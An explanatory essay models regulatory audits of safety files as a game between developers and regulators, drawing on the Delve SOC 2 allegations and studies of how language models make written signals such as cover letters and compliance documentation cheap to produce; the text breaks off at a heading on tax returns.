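# Audit games over safety evidence that is cheap to fabricate

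## The setting: a safety file, a regulator and an audit

An audit game models a contest between someone who reports on their own conduct and someone else who can check the report, but only by spending resources. Such reports include tax returns and a factory's records of its own emissions. In product regulation, the report is a safety file, which contains the documents a developer submits to show that it tested its product and that the product is safe enough to approve. A regulator reads the file and approves or rejects the product. But a developer that ran none of the tests can write much the same file, and usually in less time.

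### The Delve affair

In March 2026 an anonymous critic accused Delve, a young American company, of selling that shortcut. Two students left MIT in 2023 to build the company, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Its software helps other firms obtain security certificates, mainly SOC 2 reports. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on whether a company protects data as it claims to, and large customers often ask for one before signing a contract. The company under examination hires the accountant, who must still test its security measures independently.

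Delve's selling point was speed. In Insight Partners' funding announcement, *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* (2025), the company claimed that its platform had helped customers become compliant "in days". According to a former client, Delve's sales staff said on one call that the work would take 10 hours instead of the usual hundreds.

That former client made the accusation under a pseudonym, with help from people at other client firms. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that willing audit firms then signed them. The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. Some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict and test results, although the client had not yet supplied a signature, a description of its business or a diagram of its network. Of 494 SOC 2 reports in the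 leak, 493 contained the same stock sentence about security software. A subset of 259 reports covered how well security measures had worked over a period of months. All 259 stated that the response to security incidents was not tested because there had been none, and the same word was missing from that sentence each time. DeepDelver also alleged that the platform supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and marked training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither.

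The widely repeated figure of 493 is weaker evidence than it seems. It counts reports that share a sentence, and standard wording is normal in this trade, so it does not show that the reports were identical. The half-empty drafts are stronger evidence, because a template can properly supply a list of things to test but cannot supply the results of testing a company that nobody has yet described. However, drafts cannot show what an auditor did before signing the final version.

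Delve answered in *Response to Misleading Claims* that it issues no reports, and that licensed auditors test the controls and sign the opinions. It said that common standards can be expected to produce overlap between reports, and that the pre-filled minutes and policies were templates that customers were responsible for revising. In another statement, Delve repeated that it does not fake evidence and offered customers free re-audits. In early April the chief executive, Karun Kaushik, conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said that it was removing some audit firms from its network and halting any automation that touched audit work. He also maintained that the source was an attacker who had bought the product under false pretences, stolen data and taken it out of context.

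Some of this is now undisputed. The spreadsheet was Delve's own, and Kaushik calls it an audit tracking spreadsheet. In an e-mail to clients, which DeepDelver reproduces, he acknowledges that it linked to draft audit reports and had been open to the public. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, an early backer, had parted ways with the company. None of this proves that a signed report was false, and neither do the re-audits, since an innocent company with nervous customers might also offer them.

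How buyers used the certificates is the part of the affair that matters for an audit game. Practitioners interviewed in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, which appeared shortly before the affair, expected a savvy business partner to spot a cookie-cutter report. According to DeepDelver, quite a few large customers ticked a box and never opened the report. Others carried out a small audit by asking to see the penetration test behind it, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, and the client had no such test to show. The remaining customers trusted the report but could not have determined from its contents whether they were right to.

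### The order of play

The game reduces such cases to a developer with a product and a regulator who can approve or refuse it. They move in a fixed order.

1. The developer chooses between genuine evaluation, which means doing the tests and fixing what they find, and fabrication, which means writing a favourable file without doing the work it describes.
2. The developer submits the file. It is favourable in both cases, because a developer who evaluates genuinely repairs the faults before submitting.
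3. The regulator reads the file and approves, refuses or orders an audit. It cannot see which choice the developer made.
4. An audit may expose a fabricated file. The regulator then refuses approval and the developer pays a penalty. If the audit finds nothing wrong, the regulator approves.

We use one set of invented numbers throughout. They can be read as millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
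|---|---|---|
| *e* | Cost of genuine evaluation to the developer | 20 (5 of money, 15 of delay) |
| *f* | Cost of fabrication to the developer | 2 |
| *V* | Value of approval to the developer | 50 |
| *F* | Penalty for a developer caught fabricating, on top of losing approval | 100 |
| *B* | Regulator's gain from approving a genuinely evaluated product | 10 |
| *L* | Regulator's expected net loss from approving an unevaluated product | 30 |
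| *k* | Cost of one audit to the regulator | 3 |
| *d* | Detection rate: the chance that an audit exposes a fabricated file | 0.6 |
| *a* | False-alarm rate: the chance that an audit wrongly condemns a genuine file | 0 unless stated |
| *q* | Audit rate: the probability that the regulator audits a submitted file | to be found |
| *x* | Fabricated share: the proportion of submitted files that are fabricated | to be found |

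Three quarters of *e* is delay, which counts as a cost because a product that reaches the market half a year late has lost half a year of sales, and perhaps its lead over a rival. Fabrication saves the developer 18 when delay is counted, but only 3, the difference between 5 of money and 2, when it isn't. Delay also did the harm in the Delve story. DeepDelver's firm paid about 6,000 dollars after haggling, but it later lost several deals because customers' security reviews dragged on while it tried to do the missing work. A regulator that subsidised the tests without making them faster would do little to reduce the temptation to fabricate.

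The loss *L* of 30 is an average that already includes the many untested products that turn out to be harmless. A fabricated file carries no information about the product, so it doesn't prove that the product is dangerous. We assume that the developer could pass honest tests if it paid for them. A developer who knows that its product cannot pass, and who can win approval only by fabrication, is a concealer and will behave differently.

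### Payoffs, strategies and beliefs

A payoff is a single number for how good an outcome is for a player, counting all costs and benefits. For example, a developer who evaluates genuinely and wins approval gets 50 − 20 = 30. The full list of payoffs follows from the values above.

| What happens | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine file, approved without an audit | 50 − 20 = 30 | 10 |
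| Genuine file, audited and approved | 50 − 20 = 30 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Genuine file, refused without an audit | −20 | 0 |
| Fabricated file, approved without an audit | 50 − 2 = 48 | −30 |
| Fabricated file, audited but not exposed | 50 − 2 = 48 | −30 − 3 = −33 |
| Fabricated file, audited and exposed | −2 − 100 = −102 | −3 |
| Fabricated file, refused without an audit | −2 | 0 |

In the last column, the regulator does not profit from catching anyone, because the penalty goes to the treasury. A successful audit leaves the regulator 3 worse off than if it had refused the file unread, and its only benefit is avoiding a loss of 30.

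A strategy is a complete plan for every situation a player may meet. For example, the regulator's strategy could be to audit every file and approve those in which the audit finds nothing. A player with a mixed strategy chooses at random with fixed probabilities, like a ticket inspector who boards one tram in ten at random. The audit rate *q* describes a mixed strategy. The fabricated share *x* can also describe one, if each developer decides at random whether to fabricate, but it can equally describe a group in which some developers always fabricate and the rest never do. In both cases, the regulator faces the same probability that any one file is fabricated.

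An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, together with beliefs, in which neither side gains by changing only its own strategy and the beliefs match the behaviour. For example, when everyone drives on the right and expects others to do the same, no driver gains by moving to the left. The condition on beliefs matters more in an audit game, because the regulator acts on a guess about something it cannot see. If it believes one file in ten is fabricated when half are, the two sides are not in equilibrium, even if their behaviour looks settled. Players can be stuck in an equilibrium that they all dislike. The danger is a collapse of trust, in which every submitted file would be fabricated, so the regulator ignores files and decides using only what it knew beforehand.

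A player uses Bayes' rule to revise a belief when evidence arrives. The rule compares how often the evidence would appear if the belief were true with how often it would appear if the belief were false, weighting each by how probable that case was at the start. Suppose 10 parcels in 100 hold contraband, and a sniffer dog barks at 9 of those 10 and at 9 of the other 90. Half of the 18 parcels it barks at hold contraband, so a bark raises the probability from one tenth to one half. If the dog barked at every parcel, a bark would leave the probability at one tenth.

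Commitment is the regulator's ability to bind itself in advance to audits it will later not want to carry out. An agency required by statute to audit one file in five must do so even in a year when it expects to find nothing. Without commitment, the regulator decides whether to audit each file when it arrives, and a developer who can predict that decision will plan around it. Most real agencies fall between these two cases. They have limited commitment, which means they can bind themselves only to some instruments, only to a minimum audit rate, or only with some credibility. An example is an agency that has announced an audit programme but depends on next year's budget to pay for it.

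### Fabrication, selection and error

The game does not model every way a safety file can mislead. A developer who runs ten tests and reports only the eight that went well has fabricated nothing, and every sentence in the file is true. An auditor who checks each reported test against its raw records will find them all in order, and will miss the deception unless the records also reveal the two omitted tests. Selective reporting takes more work than fabrication, because the developer has to run the tests, and catching it requires an audit that looks for tests missing from the file.

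Honest error differs from fabrication because the developer believes the file it submits. Someone may have copied a figure wrongly, or an instrument may have drifted. An auditor who finds the discrepancy may take it for fraud, and such misjudgments are one source of the false-alarm rate *a*. Setting *a* to 0 assumes that auditors can always tell an error from a fabrication, which overstates their ability.

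A weak but real test is the closest case to the border between weak evidence and fabrication. DeepDelver says that Delve accepted an automated scan for known vulnerabilities in place of the penetration test that the client had paid for. If the file had called it a scan, the evidence would have been weak but accurate, and a reader who knew the difference could have discounted it. By this account, however, the client's public security page listed a penetration test, which is fabrication because it describes work that nobody did.

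The dispute over Delve's templates shows that the text of a file is little help in drawing these lines. Minutes drafted in advance are a convenience if the board then meets and corrects them, but a fabrication if the client clicks "accept" and no meeting takes place. Delve defends the practice by pointing to the first use and DeepDelver attacks it by pointing to the second, though the text could be identical in both. The game also assumes that the developer knows which kind of file it is submitting, but if the allegations are true, some of Delve's clients may not have known.

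### What remains to be found

Two symbols in the table have no value yet. The first is *x*, the share of favourable files that are fabricated, which determines what the regulator should believe about the work behind such a file. The second is *q*, how often the regulator must audit. The two must be worked out together, because developers are more willing to fabricate files when audits are rare, and the regulator has less reason to pay for audits when it expects nearly every file to be genuine.

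## What a favourable file proves when faking is cheaper than testing

Suppose for now that the regulator never audits. It must approve or refuse based only on the file and its knowledge of the payoffs.

### How far to believe a favourable file

Suppose a regulator receives 100 files, 10 of them fabricated. All 100 are favourable, so reading any one of them doesn't change the 10 per cent chance that it is fabricated.

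Length and polish are evidence only if they differ between genuine and fabricated files. Suppose 10 of 100 files are fabricated. Half of the genuine files are well written, but nine in ten of the fabrications are, because a language model writes fluently by default. The well-written files then include 45 genuine ones and 9 fabrications, so good prose would be a mild warning, raising the chance of fabrication from one in ten to one in six. If both kinds of file are equally polished, the regulator learns nothing from the polish, and the chance of fabrication remains the fabricated share *x*.

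Approving an unaudited file gains the regulator 10 if the file is genuine and loses it 30 if the file is a fabrication. On average it gets

10(1 − *x*) − 30*x* = 10 − 40*x*.

Refusal gives 0, so the regulator should approve only while *x* is at most *B*/(*B* + *L*), which here is 25 per cent. One bad approval cancels the gain from three good ones, so the regulator needs at least three genuine files for every fabrication. At a fabricated share of 10 per cent, approval gains it 6 per file on average, and at 50 per cent it loses 10. A regulator of more dangerous products, with *L* at 90, could tolerate a share of only 10 per cent.

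### Why the file cannot prove the work

The regulator can use the 25 per cent rule to decide what to do about a given *x*, but developers determine *x*. If the regulator approves unaudited files, a developer gets 48 by fabricating and 30 by testing. If it refuses them, the developer loses 2 by fabricating and 20 by testing. Fabrication is better by 18 in both cases, and also when the regulator approves some files at random, because both kinds of file have the same chance of approval.

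So without audits every submitted file would be a fabrication. The regulator knows this and refuses them all, and a developer who foresees the refusal submits nothing, saving the 2 it would have spent on fabrication. This is the collapse of trust, and it leaves both sides worse off than genuine evaluation and approval, which would have given the developer 30 and the regulator 10. A single honest developer can't avoid this outcome, because its file looks like any other. It would spend 20 on the tests and still be refused.

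Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the standard economic account of how a costly act can reveal something about the person who performs it. Employers can see an applicant's education but not their ability. In Spence's numerical example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Suppose that employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. The more productive workers will get the education, because it costs them 0.75 and raises their wage by 1, while the less productive workers will not, because it would cost them 1.5. The employers' belief that educated workers produce more then proves correct, even though education in this example does not make anyone more productive.

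Spence's signalling model depends on an assumption he called critical, that the signal costs less for those who deserve the reward. Without it, all applicants buy the same amount of education and employers cannot tell them apart. The audit game reverses this assumption, since a favourable file costs 20 for a developer who did the work and 2 for one who didn't. Spence's workers also cannot choose their ability, whereas a developer chooses whether to deserve approval, so the lower cost of faking attracts even those who could have passed honest tests.

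The condition fails even though a developer who has finished the tests can write up the results for next to nothing. The developer decides whether to test before it has any results, so it compares the 20 that testing costs with the 2 that fabrication costs. A small difference in writing costs also wouldn't separate those who happened to have tested from those who hadn't, because a fabricator will pay 2 for an approval worth 50. Fabrication would have to cost more than 20 for the file alone to prove that the work was done, and more than 50 to keep out a concealer, which gains nothing by testing.

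*Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) applies Spence's condition to legal memoranda, software and other expert work. It is a working paper by a consultant who declares his interest in running a compliance advisory firm and does not claim to have estimated its parameters. Bauer argues that when every provider can produce a persuasive document for almost nothing, clients can no longer judge competence by the document and must look for a promise to pay if the work fails. Such a promise costs more to a provider who is likelier to fail, so it satisfies Spence's condition. But it works only if the client can prove the failure and the provider can pay. If clients can prove only half of all failures, the provider has to promise twice the client's loss to cover it on average. The penalty *F* has the same weakness, because a regulator that never audits never establishes that anyone owes it.

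### Cheap talk, hard evidence and costly lies

The example sets the cost of a false file at 2. Economists have worked out what happens when lying is free, impossible, or possible at a cost.

In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. In their model, an informed adviser speaks to a decision-maker whose interests differ somewhat from the adviser's. They proved that the adviser can convey only a rough indication of the truth, such as "low" or "high", which gets rougher as their interests diverge. When the interests diverge far enough, the decision-maker ignores the adviser. A department head who wants a slightly larger budget than the finance director thinks right can still communicate a little, but one who wants the largest possible budget whatever the facts cannot. A developer who wants approval whether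 or not it has tested is like the second department head.

Statements that are free to make are sometimes informative. *Sorting through Cheap Talk* describes an experiment in a large online labour market that let employers state how much they were willing to pay for more experienced workers. Workers could use the statement to decide where to apply and how much to ask for, and in the paper's model it is informative under certain conditions. An employer looking for cheap labour has a reason not to claim it will pay more, since the claim would attract expensive applicants. A developer that overstates its testing faces no such consequence unless somebody checks.

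Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, studied the opposite case, in which a seller can keep quiet but cannot make a false claim. Suppose that products have a certified quality from 1 to 10, that disclosure is free and that buyers know every seller holds a certificate. The seller with a 10 shows it. Buyers now value the silent products at 5, the average of the other nine, so the seller with a 9 shows its certificate too, then the seller with an 8, and so on until buyers take silence to mean a 1. Economists call this unraveling. If nobody could forge a test record, developers who had tested would hand theirs over, and the regulator could treat a missing record as a missing test. This is why signed records are attractive. The argument also requires the regulator to know what evidence exists. If a developer runs ten tests and submits eight, a regulator who doesn't know about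 the other two cannot hold their absence against it.

Real falsification usually lies between these extremes. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, give the example of parents who submit a false address to get a child into a better school, which is possible but takes some trouble. In an early study, Jeffrey Lacker and John Weinberg (1989) examined contracts for sharing risk when one party can falsify what happened at a cost. According to Perez-Richet and Skreta, Lacker and Weinberg worked out the best contracts that give nobody a reason to falsify, and showed that a contract that tolerates some falsification can do better.

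Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models a sender who always wants to seem better than he is and who incurs a cost for lying. The sender almost always exaggerates. How much he exaggerates and how much the reader can still learn depend on that cost. However high it is, some senders bunch together on the highest claims, where the reader cannot tell them apart. A safety file that ends in "passed" is an extreme case of this bunching, because "passed" is the highest claim and everyone makes it.

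The reader in such a model knows about the exaggeration and allows for it, but real readers may not. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) point to evidence that financial analysts' overoptimistic recommendations deceive some investors. A regulator that took safety files at face value would do worse than one that ignored them, because it would lose 30 on every fabrication it approved.

Reluctance to lie also helps explain why fabrication is not universal where audits are rare. Some people dislike lying, and some fear that a colleague will talk. Suppose we give that reluctance a numerical value that differs between developers. Those with a value above 18 will test, and the rest will fabricate. The regulator can then approve unaudited files if at least three quarters of all files come from the developers who test.

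Cheaper fabrication can also do damage this way. If fabrication had once cost 12, it would have saved 8 compared with testing, and a developer with a reluctance worth 10 would have tested. At a cost of 2 it saves 18, so the same developer fabricates. A developer with no reluctance would fabricate at either cost, because both are lower than the cost of testing. Most of the temptation in this example comes from the delay and would exist without language models, but by making fabrication cheaper they lead some developers who used to resist to fabricate.

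### How cheap documents have become

The closest direct evidence on safety files comes from *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models judge compliance with the European Union's AI Act. The team needed technical documentation like that a company might produce to show that its high-risk AI system obeys the law. Little or none is public, and paying experts to write it would have been too expensive, so they had a language model write it.

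They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, chosen partly for its price. The model first made up an AI system, such as one for credit scoring or exam proctoring. It then wrote a brief on whether and how that system should breach one article of the Act, followed by an excerpt of documentation to fit the brief. Three legal specialists read each of the 120 excerpts and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was to be realistic, consistent and like something a large European company might give its assessor. The median rating was 4, meaning a high probability.

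This is good evidence that plausible documentation is easy to produce, but it does not show that experts cannot recognise a fake. All 120 excerpts came from the model, so nobody knows how the same readers would have rated real ones. The readers included law students and recent graduates. Each excerpt also dealt with a single article, whereas a full file has to be consistent throughout.

The specialists also scored how likely each described system was to comply with the law, and 154 of their 360 scores were a 4 or a 5, even though none of the systems existed. The specialists weren't at fault, since their task was to judge the system on the page, but their scores show how little a competent reading can establish about whether anyone did the work. Automating the reading wouldn't help, because a model would be judging the same descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, came within one point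 of the median specialist on all but 7 of the excerpts.

Job applications provide a better test of how readers are affected when writing becomes easy to produce, because researchers can observe who gets hired and how the work turns out. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. They had a language model score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation above average improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, for jobs that paid between $30 and $250. By the spring and summer of 2024, that figure had fallen to about $15.

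Employers had good reason to care less. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote a better one, and a better proposal predicted that the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, proposal quality did not measurably predict that outcome. Proposals from the platform's own AI writing tool averaged 155 words and scored nearly 12 out of 18, compared with 89 words and about 5 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that took more time scored lower. Time spent on the application still predicted a good result, but employers couldn't see how long a worker had spent and could no longer infer it from the text.

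The old signal reflected only about a minute and a half of the average worker's time, spent reading the job post and writing a reply. Even that little effort can sort applicants if careless ones don't think it worthwhile, which suggests that making writing easier could also spoil signals that nobody thought of as safeguards.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform in the months around April 2023, when the writing tool arrived. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. Experienced employers adjusted more than inexperienced ones, and employers overall gave more weight to work histories, which newcomers do not have. An honest developer with no track record could expect the same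 treatment from a regulator that had stopped believing files.

How much harm this did is less clear. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the period before ChatGPT and used it to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing. In that simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. In the actual market, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in the rate at which workers completed jobs, though their data end five months after the tool's launch.

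Two studies away from that platform also find a loss of information. In the field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters most, but mainly in the standard passages that recruiters care little about, so the applicants got no more interviews. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT increased employers' and investors' errors in judging expertise by 4 to 9 per cent, and these evaluators asked for more of the costlier kinds of evidence, such as background investigations.

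Cowgill and colleagues also found an exception among people from countries where English is not the main language. In their theory, AI can make writing more informative if it helps experts more than everyone else, and it did so in this group by removing a language barrier that had hidden what the experts knew. A small developer with sound tests and clumsy English might benefit in the same way. But the exception requires the tool to help developers with real results more than it helps fabricators, and a model that will write up tests nobody ran helps fabricators at least as much.

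Cover letters are an imperfect stand-in for safety files. A cover letter advertises ability, and the employer soon finds out whether the worker can do the job. A safety file describes particular acts that either took place or didn't. None of these studies measures *f* or *x* for safety files, but they support Ferrara's (2026) broader argument in *The Generative AI Paradox* that many institutions built their procedures for a time when certain proofs were hard to fake.

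### Making fabricators wait

The regulator cannot restore the old cost of writing a file, but it can take away the time that fabricators save. Suppose it accepts a file only after a compulsory wait as long as a real evaluation, say six months. A developer who tests spends those months testing, so the wait adds no delay. A fabricator still pays 2 to write the file, but the delay now costs it another 15.

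| | No waiting period | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of genuine evaluation, *e* | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of fabrication, *f* | 2 | 2 + 15 = 17 |
| Saving from fabrication, *e* − *f* | 18 | 3 |
| Developer's payoff, genuine file approved | 30 | 30 |
| Developer's payoff, fabricated file approved | 48 | 33 |

The remaining 3 is the saving in money alone. It stays at 3 however much a month of delay costs, because both kinds of developer now wait equally long. The rule is therefore most useful where a race to market makes delay most expensive.

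The wait alone does not make a favourable file credible. Fabrication is still cheaper than testing, so developers who care only about money will still fabricate, and the regulator that never audits will still refuse them. But the wait does allow other deterrents to be weaker. A reluctance to lie worth 4 is now enough to make a developer test, where before it had to be worth more than 18, and audits can be less frequent.

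Honest developers lose nothing only if the wait matches their own testing schedule. A six-month delay costs 15, or 2.5 a month, so a developer that could finish proper tests in four months would lose 5 by waiting two more. It would also have little reason to make its tests faster. The wait must also start when the developer hands over a finished version of the product. If a fabricator could register three months early and keep building, half of its wait would cost it nothing and *f* would be only 9.5.

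A more troubling objection is that fabricators will spend the six months improving their files. This gains them nothing if nobody audits and the regulator ignores polish, but some readers do respond to polish. Cui and colleagues found that most workers sent AI-written letters with little or no editing, but that those who spent longer editing were more likely to get an offer. One standard deviation more editing time was associated with an offer rate 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference of about two thirds of the average rate for such letters. The editing may not have caused the offers, since workers may have taken more care over jobs that suited them. A regulator should still expect a file with six months' work in it to look better than one written in an afternoon.

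Polish could be more valuable when there are audits, because a fabricator might use the waiting period to invent raw records that agree with the file, which would lower the detection rate. Suppose the regulator audits one file in five. A fabricator that is exposed loses 150 from the lost approval and the penalty, so at a detection rate of 0.6 its expected loss from audits is 0.2 × 0.6 × 150 = 18. The waiting period adds 15 to its costs. Better forgery would fully offset that 15 only if it cut the detection rate from 0.6 to 0.1.

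Better forgery also costs money. Once the delay is unavoidable, real tests cost only 3 more than a basic fabrication, so a developer who would have to spend more than 3 on convincing records might as well do the tests. A concealer doesn't have that choice, because its product would fail them. Approval is still worth 33 to it after the wait and the basic file, so if better records guaranteed approval, it could spend almost 33 on them and still come out ahead.

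## The game when the regulator cannot promise to audit

Suppose the regulator can now audit but cannot commit to an audit policy in advance. When a file arrives, it pays 3 for an audit only if the audit is worth that much to it at that point. It may announce any policy beforehand, but developers will believe the announcement only if they expect the regulator to want to follow it once the file arrives.

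### Why no fixed policy lasts

Suppose the regulator audits every file. A fabricator then has a 0.4 chance of gaining 48 and a 0.6 chance of losing 102, for an average of −42. Testing gives 30, so every developer tests. But each audit then costs 3 and finds no fabrication, so the regulator would do better to approve the files without auditing them.

Approving every file unaudited can't last either, since every developer would then fabricate and the regulator would lose 30 on each approval.

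The regulator's best choice depends on the fabricated share *x*. Approving without an audit gives 10 − 40*x*, as before. If the regulator audits and approves whatever passes, it gains 10 on each genuine file, loses 30 on the 40 per cent of fabrications that the audit misses, and pays 3 every time. On average it gets

10(1 − *x*) − 0.4 × 30*x* − 3 = 7 − 22*x*.

| Fabricated share *x* | Approve without an audit | Audit, approve if clean | Refuse |
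|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 5.9 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 50% | −10 | −4 | 0 |

A regulator that cannot commit to auditing will audit only when *x* is between 1/6 and 7/22 (about 17 to 32 per cent), because only then is auditing its best choice. When fabrication is rarer, audits would catch too few fabrications to be worthwhile, so the regulator accepts the evidence without one. When fabrication is more common, so many fabrications would get past an audit that refusing everything is better.

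### The audit rate and the fabricated share

If every fixed policy gives one side a reason to change, then in equilibrium each side must be indifferent among the actions it takes. We can find the equilibrium by working out what makes each side indifferent.

A developer who tests gets *V* − *e*. One who fabricates gets *V* − *f*, except that with probability *qd* an audit exposes it, and it then loses the approval and pays the penalty as well. Setting the two equal gives

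*V* − *e* = *V* − *f* − *qd*(*V* + *F*), so *q*\* = (*e* − *f*) / (*d*(*V* + *F*)).

In the example, *q*\* = 18 / (0.6 × 150) = 0.20. Every developer prefers to fabricate if the regulator audits fewer than one file in five, and to test if it audits more.

The regulator pays *k* for an audit, which prevents a loss of *L* if the file is a fabrication and the audit exposes it. An audit is worth exactly its cost when

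*k* = *xdL*, so *x*\* = *k* / (*dL*).

In the example, *x*\* = 3 / (0.6 × 30) = 1/6. One favourable file in six is therefore fabricated, and a regulator that has only read the file should believe with probability 5/6 that the developer did the work.

With 600 files, 100 are fabrications. The regulator audits 120 files, which include 20 of the fabrications, and exposes 12 of them. It approves the other 588 files, of which 88, or 15 per cent, are fabrications. The 120 audits cost 360, and the 12 exposures prevent losses of 30 each, also 360 in total, so the regulator ends up with 2,000, or 3.3 per file, the same as if it had approved the same 600 files unaudited. Without audits, though, the fabricated share would have risen above one sixth. If every developer had tested and the regulator had audited nothing, it would have got 6,000.

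Developers get an average payoff of 30 whether they test or fabricate. An honest developer is therefore no worse off when others cheat, and the regulator bears all the losses from the fabrication that remains.

### When this equilibrium exists

The regulator must be willing to approve the files it doesn't audit, so *x*\* must not exceed the 25 per cent limit, *B*/(*B* + *L*). In terms of the cost of an audit,

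*k* ≤ *dLB* / (*B* + *L*) = 4.5.

If an audit cost 6, it would be worth its cost only once a third of the files were fabricated, and by then the regulator would prefer to refuse them all. It would therefore never want to audit, whatever share of the files were fabricated.

The audit rate *q*\* must also be at most 1, because the regulator can't audit more than every file. This holds easily in the example, but it would fail if there were no penalty and genuine evaluation cost 40. Fabrication would then save 38, while the fabricator would lose only 0.6 × 50 = 30 on average even if the regulator audited every file.

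If either condition fails, the outcome depends on what the regulator would do without any file. If *L* is negative, an unevaluated product does more good than harm on average, as a minor change to a long-established product might. The regulator then approves products based on what it already knows. An audit could only cost it money or lead it to refuse something worth approving, so it doesn't audit, and developers who must submit a file fabricate one. If *L* is positive, the regulator can't trust the files and refuses every product.

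Trust can also collapse when both conditions hold. Suppose the regulator believes that any file it receives will be a fabrication. It would lose 15 on average by auditing such a file and approving it if clean, so it refuses without an audit, and developers again submit nothing. With no files coming in, the regulator sees no evidence against its belief, and neither side gains by changing course alone. To start auditing, the regulator would need some reason to believe that at least 68 per cent of incoming files were genuine.

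So with the same numbers, a market can reach an outcome in which five files in six are genuine or one in which the regulator refuses every file. The payoffs do not determine which it reaches, but its history might, since a regulator that has just seen a scandal could start out much more suspicious of the files than one that hasn't.

### What changes fabrication and what changes only auditing

The two formulas have only *d* in common. The developer's other payoffs determine how often the regulator audits, and the regulator's other payoffs determine how many files are fabricated. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

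| Change to the example | Audit rate *q*\* | Fabricated share *x*\* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 16.7% |
| Fabrication costs 11 instead of 2 | 0.10 | 16.7% |
| Compulsory six-month wait, so fabrication costs 17 | 0.03 | 16.7% |
| Penalty is 250 instead of 100 | 0.10 | 16.7% |
| Approval is worth 80 instead of 50 | 0.17 | 16.7% |
| An audit costs 1.5 instead of 3 | 0.20 | 8.3% |
| Detection rate is 0.9 instead of 0.6 | 0.13 | 11.1% |
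| Loss from an unevaluated product is 90 instead of 30 | 0.20 | 5.6% |

Suppose language models reduce the cost of fabrication from 11 to 2. The saving from fabrication doubles from 9 to 18, and at the old audit rate of one file in ten every developer would now fabricate. But once the fabricated share rises above one sixth, an extra audit benefits the regulator more than it costs, so the regulator raises the audit rate to one file in five. At that rate developers are again indifferent between fabricating and not, and the fabricated share returns to one sixth. Out of 600 files the regulator now audits 120 instead of 60 and exposes 12 fabrications instead of 6. Its total payoff remains 2,000 because the benefit of the extra audits equals their cost.

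This result is reassuring only if the regulator can double its audits. If its maximum audit rate were below 0.20, it could not restore the developers' indifference.

A heavier penalty, by contrast, reduces auditing but not fabrication. If the regulator went on auditing one file in five, a penalty of 250 would stop all fabrication. But audits would then find nothing, so the regulator would cut them back until developers were tempted again. In the new equilibrium, the regulator does half as many audits and the fabricated share is the same as before. The waiting period in the table also leaves the fabricated share unchanged, though it cuts the audit rate even further.

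A more valuable approval reduces auditing because it gives a fabricator more to lose. A larger reward usually makes cheating more attractive, but here an honest developer gets the same reward, so raising *V* doesn't change what fabrication saves.

Fabrication itself falls only if something makes the regulator more willing to audit. Cheaper audits, audits that detect more, and a higher *L* all do this, so files for more dangerous products are more often genuine in this equilibrium. But the expected loss from fabrication in an unaudited file stays the same as *L* rises, because the fabricated share falls in proportion. That loss is *x*\**L* = *k*/*d*, which is 5 in the example whether *L* is 30 and one file in six is fabricated, or *L* is 90 and one in eighteen is.

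### Concealers

A concealer can't pass honest tests, so it chooses between fabricating a file and staying out of the market. Fabrication brings it *V* − *f* = 48 if nobody exposes it, against nothing if it stays out, so its temptation is 48 where an ordinary developer's is 18. The audit rate that deters it is

(*V* − *f*) / (*d*(*V* + *F*)) = 48 / 90 = 0.53.

At the equilibrium rate of 0.20, a concealer still expects to gain 30.

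Concealers don't raise the fabricated share as long as they submit fewer than a sixth of the files. If 5 files in 100 come from concealers, ordinary developers fabricate about 12 instead of 17. Audits become worthwhile at the same total number of fabricated files, so the regulator still audits one file in five.

A small increase in the share of developers who are concealers, from just below one sixth to just above, can raise the necessary audit rate from 0.20 to 0.53. Suppose 20 of every 100 developers are concealers. If they all submitted, at least a fifth of the files would be fabricated even if every other developer tested. Audits would then be worth more than they cost, so the regulator would raise the audit rate past 0.20, at which point all the ordinary developers would test, and keep raising it until concealers began to stay away, at 0.53. In the resulting equilibrium, 16 of the 20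 concealers submit files alongside the 80 genuine ones, which again makes the fabricated share one sixth.

This calculation sets the loss at 30 for every fabricated file. The loss from a concealer's file is probably higher, because a product that its own maker knows to be unsafe is likely to be worse than an average untested one. If that loss were 60, the regulator would start auditing when concealers submitted only one file in twelve. But the regulator can't tell the two kinds of fabricator apart in advance, and an audit that exposes a fabrication may not reveal whether the product could have passed.

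### Tax returns

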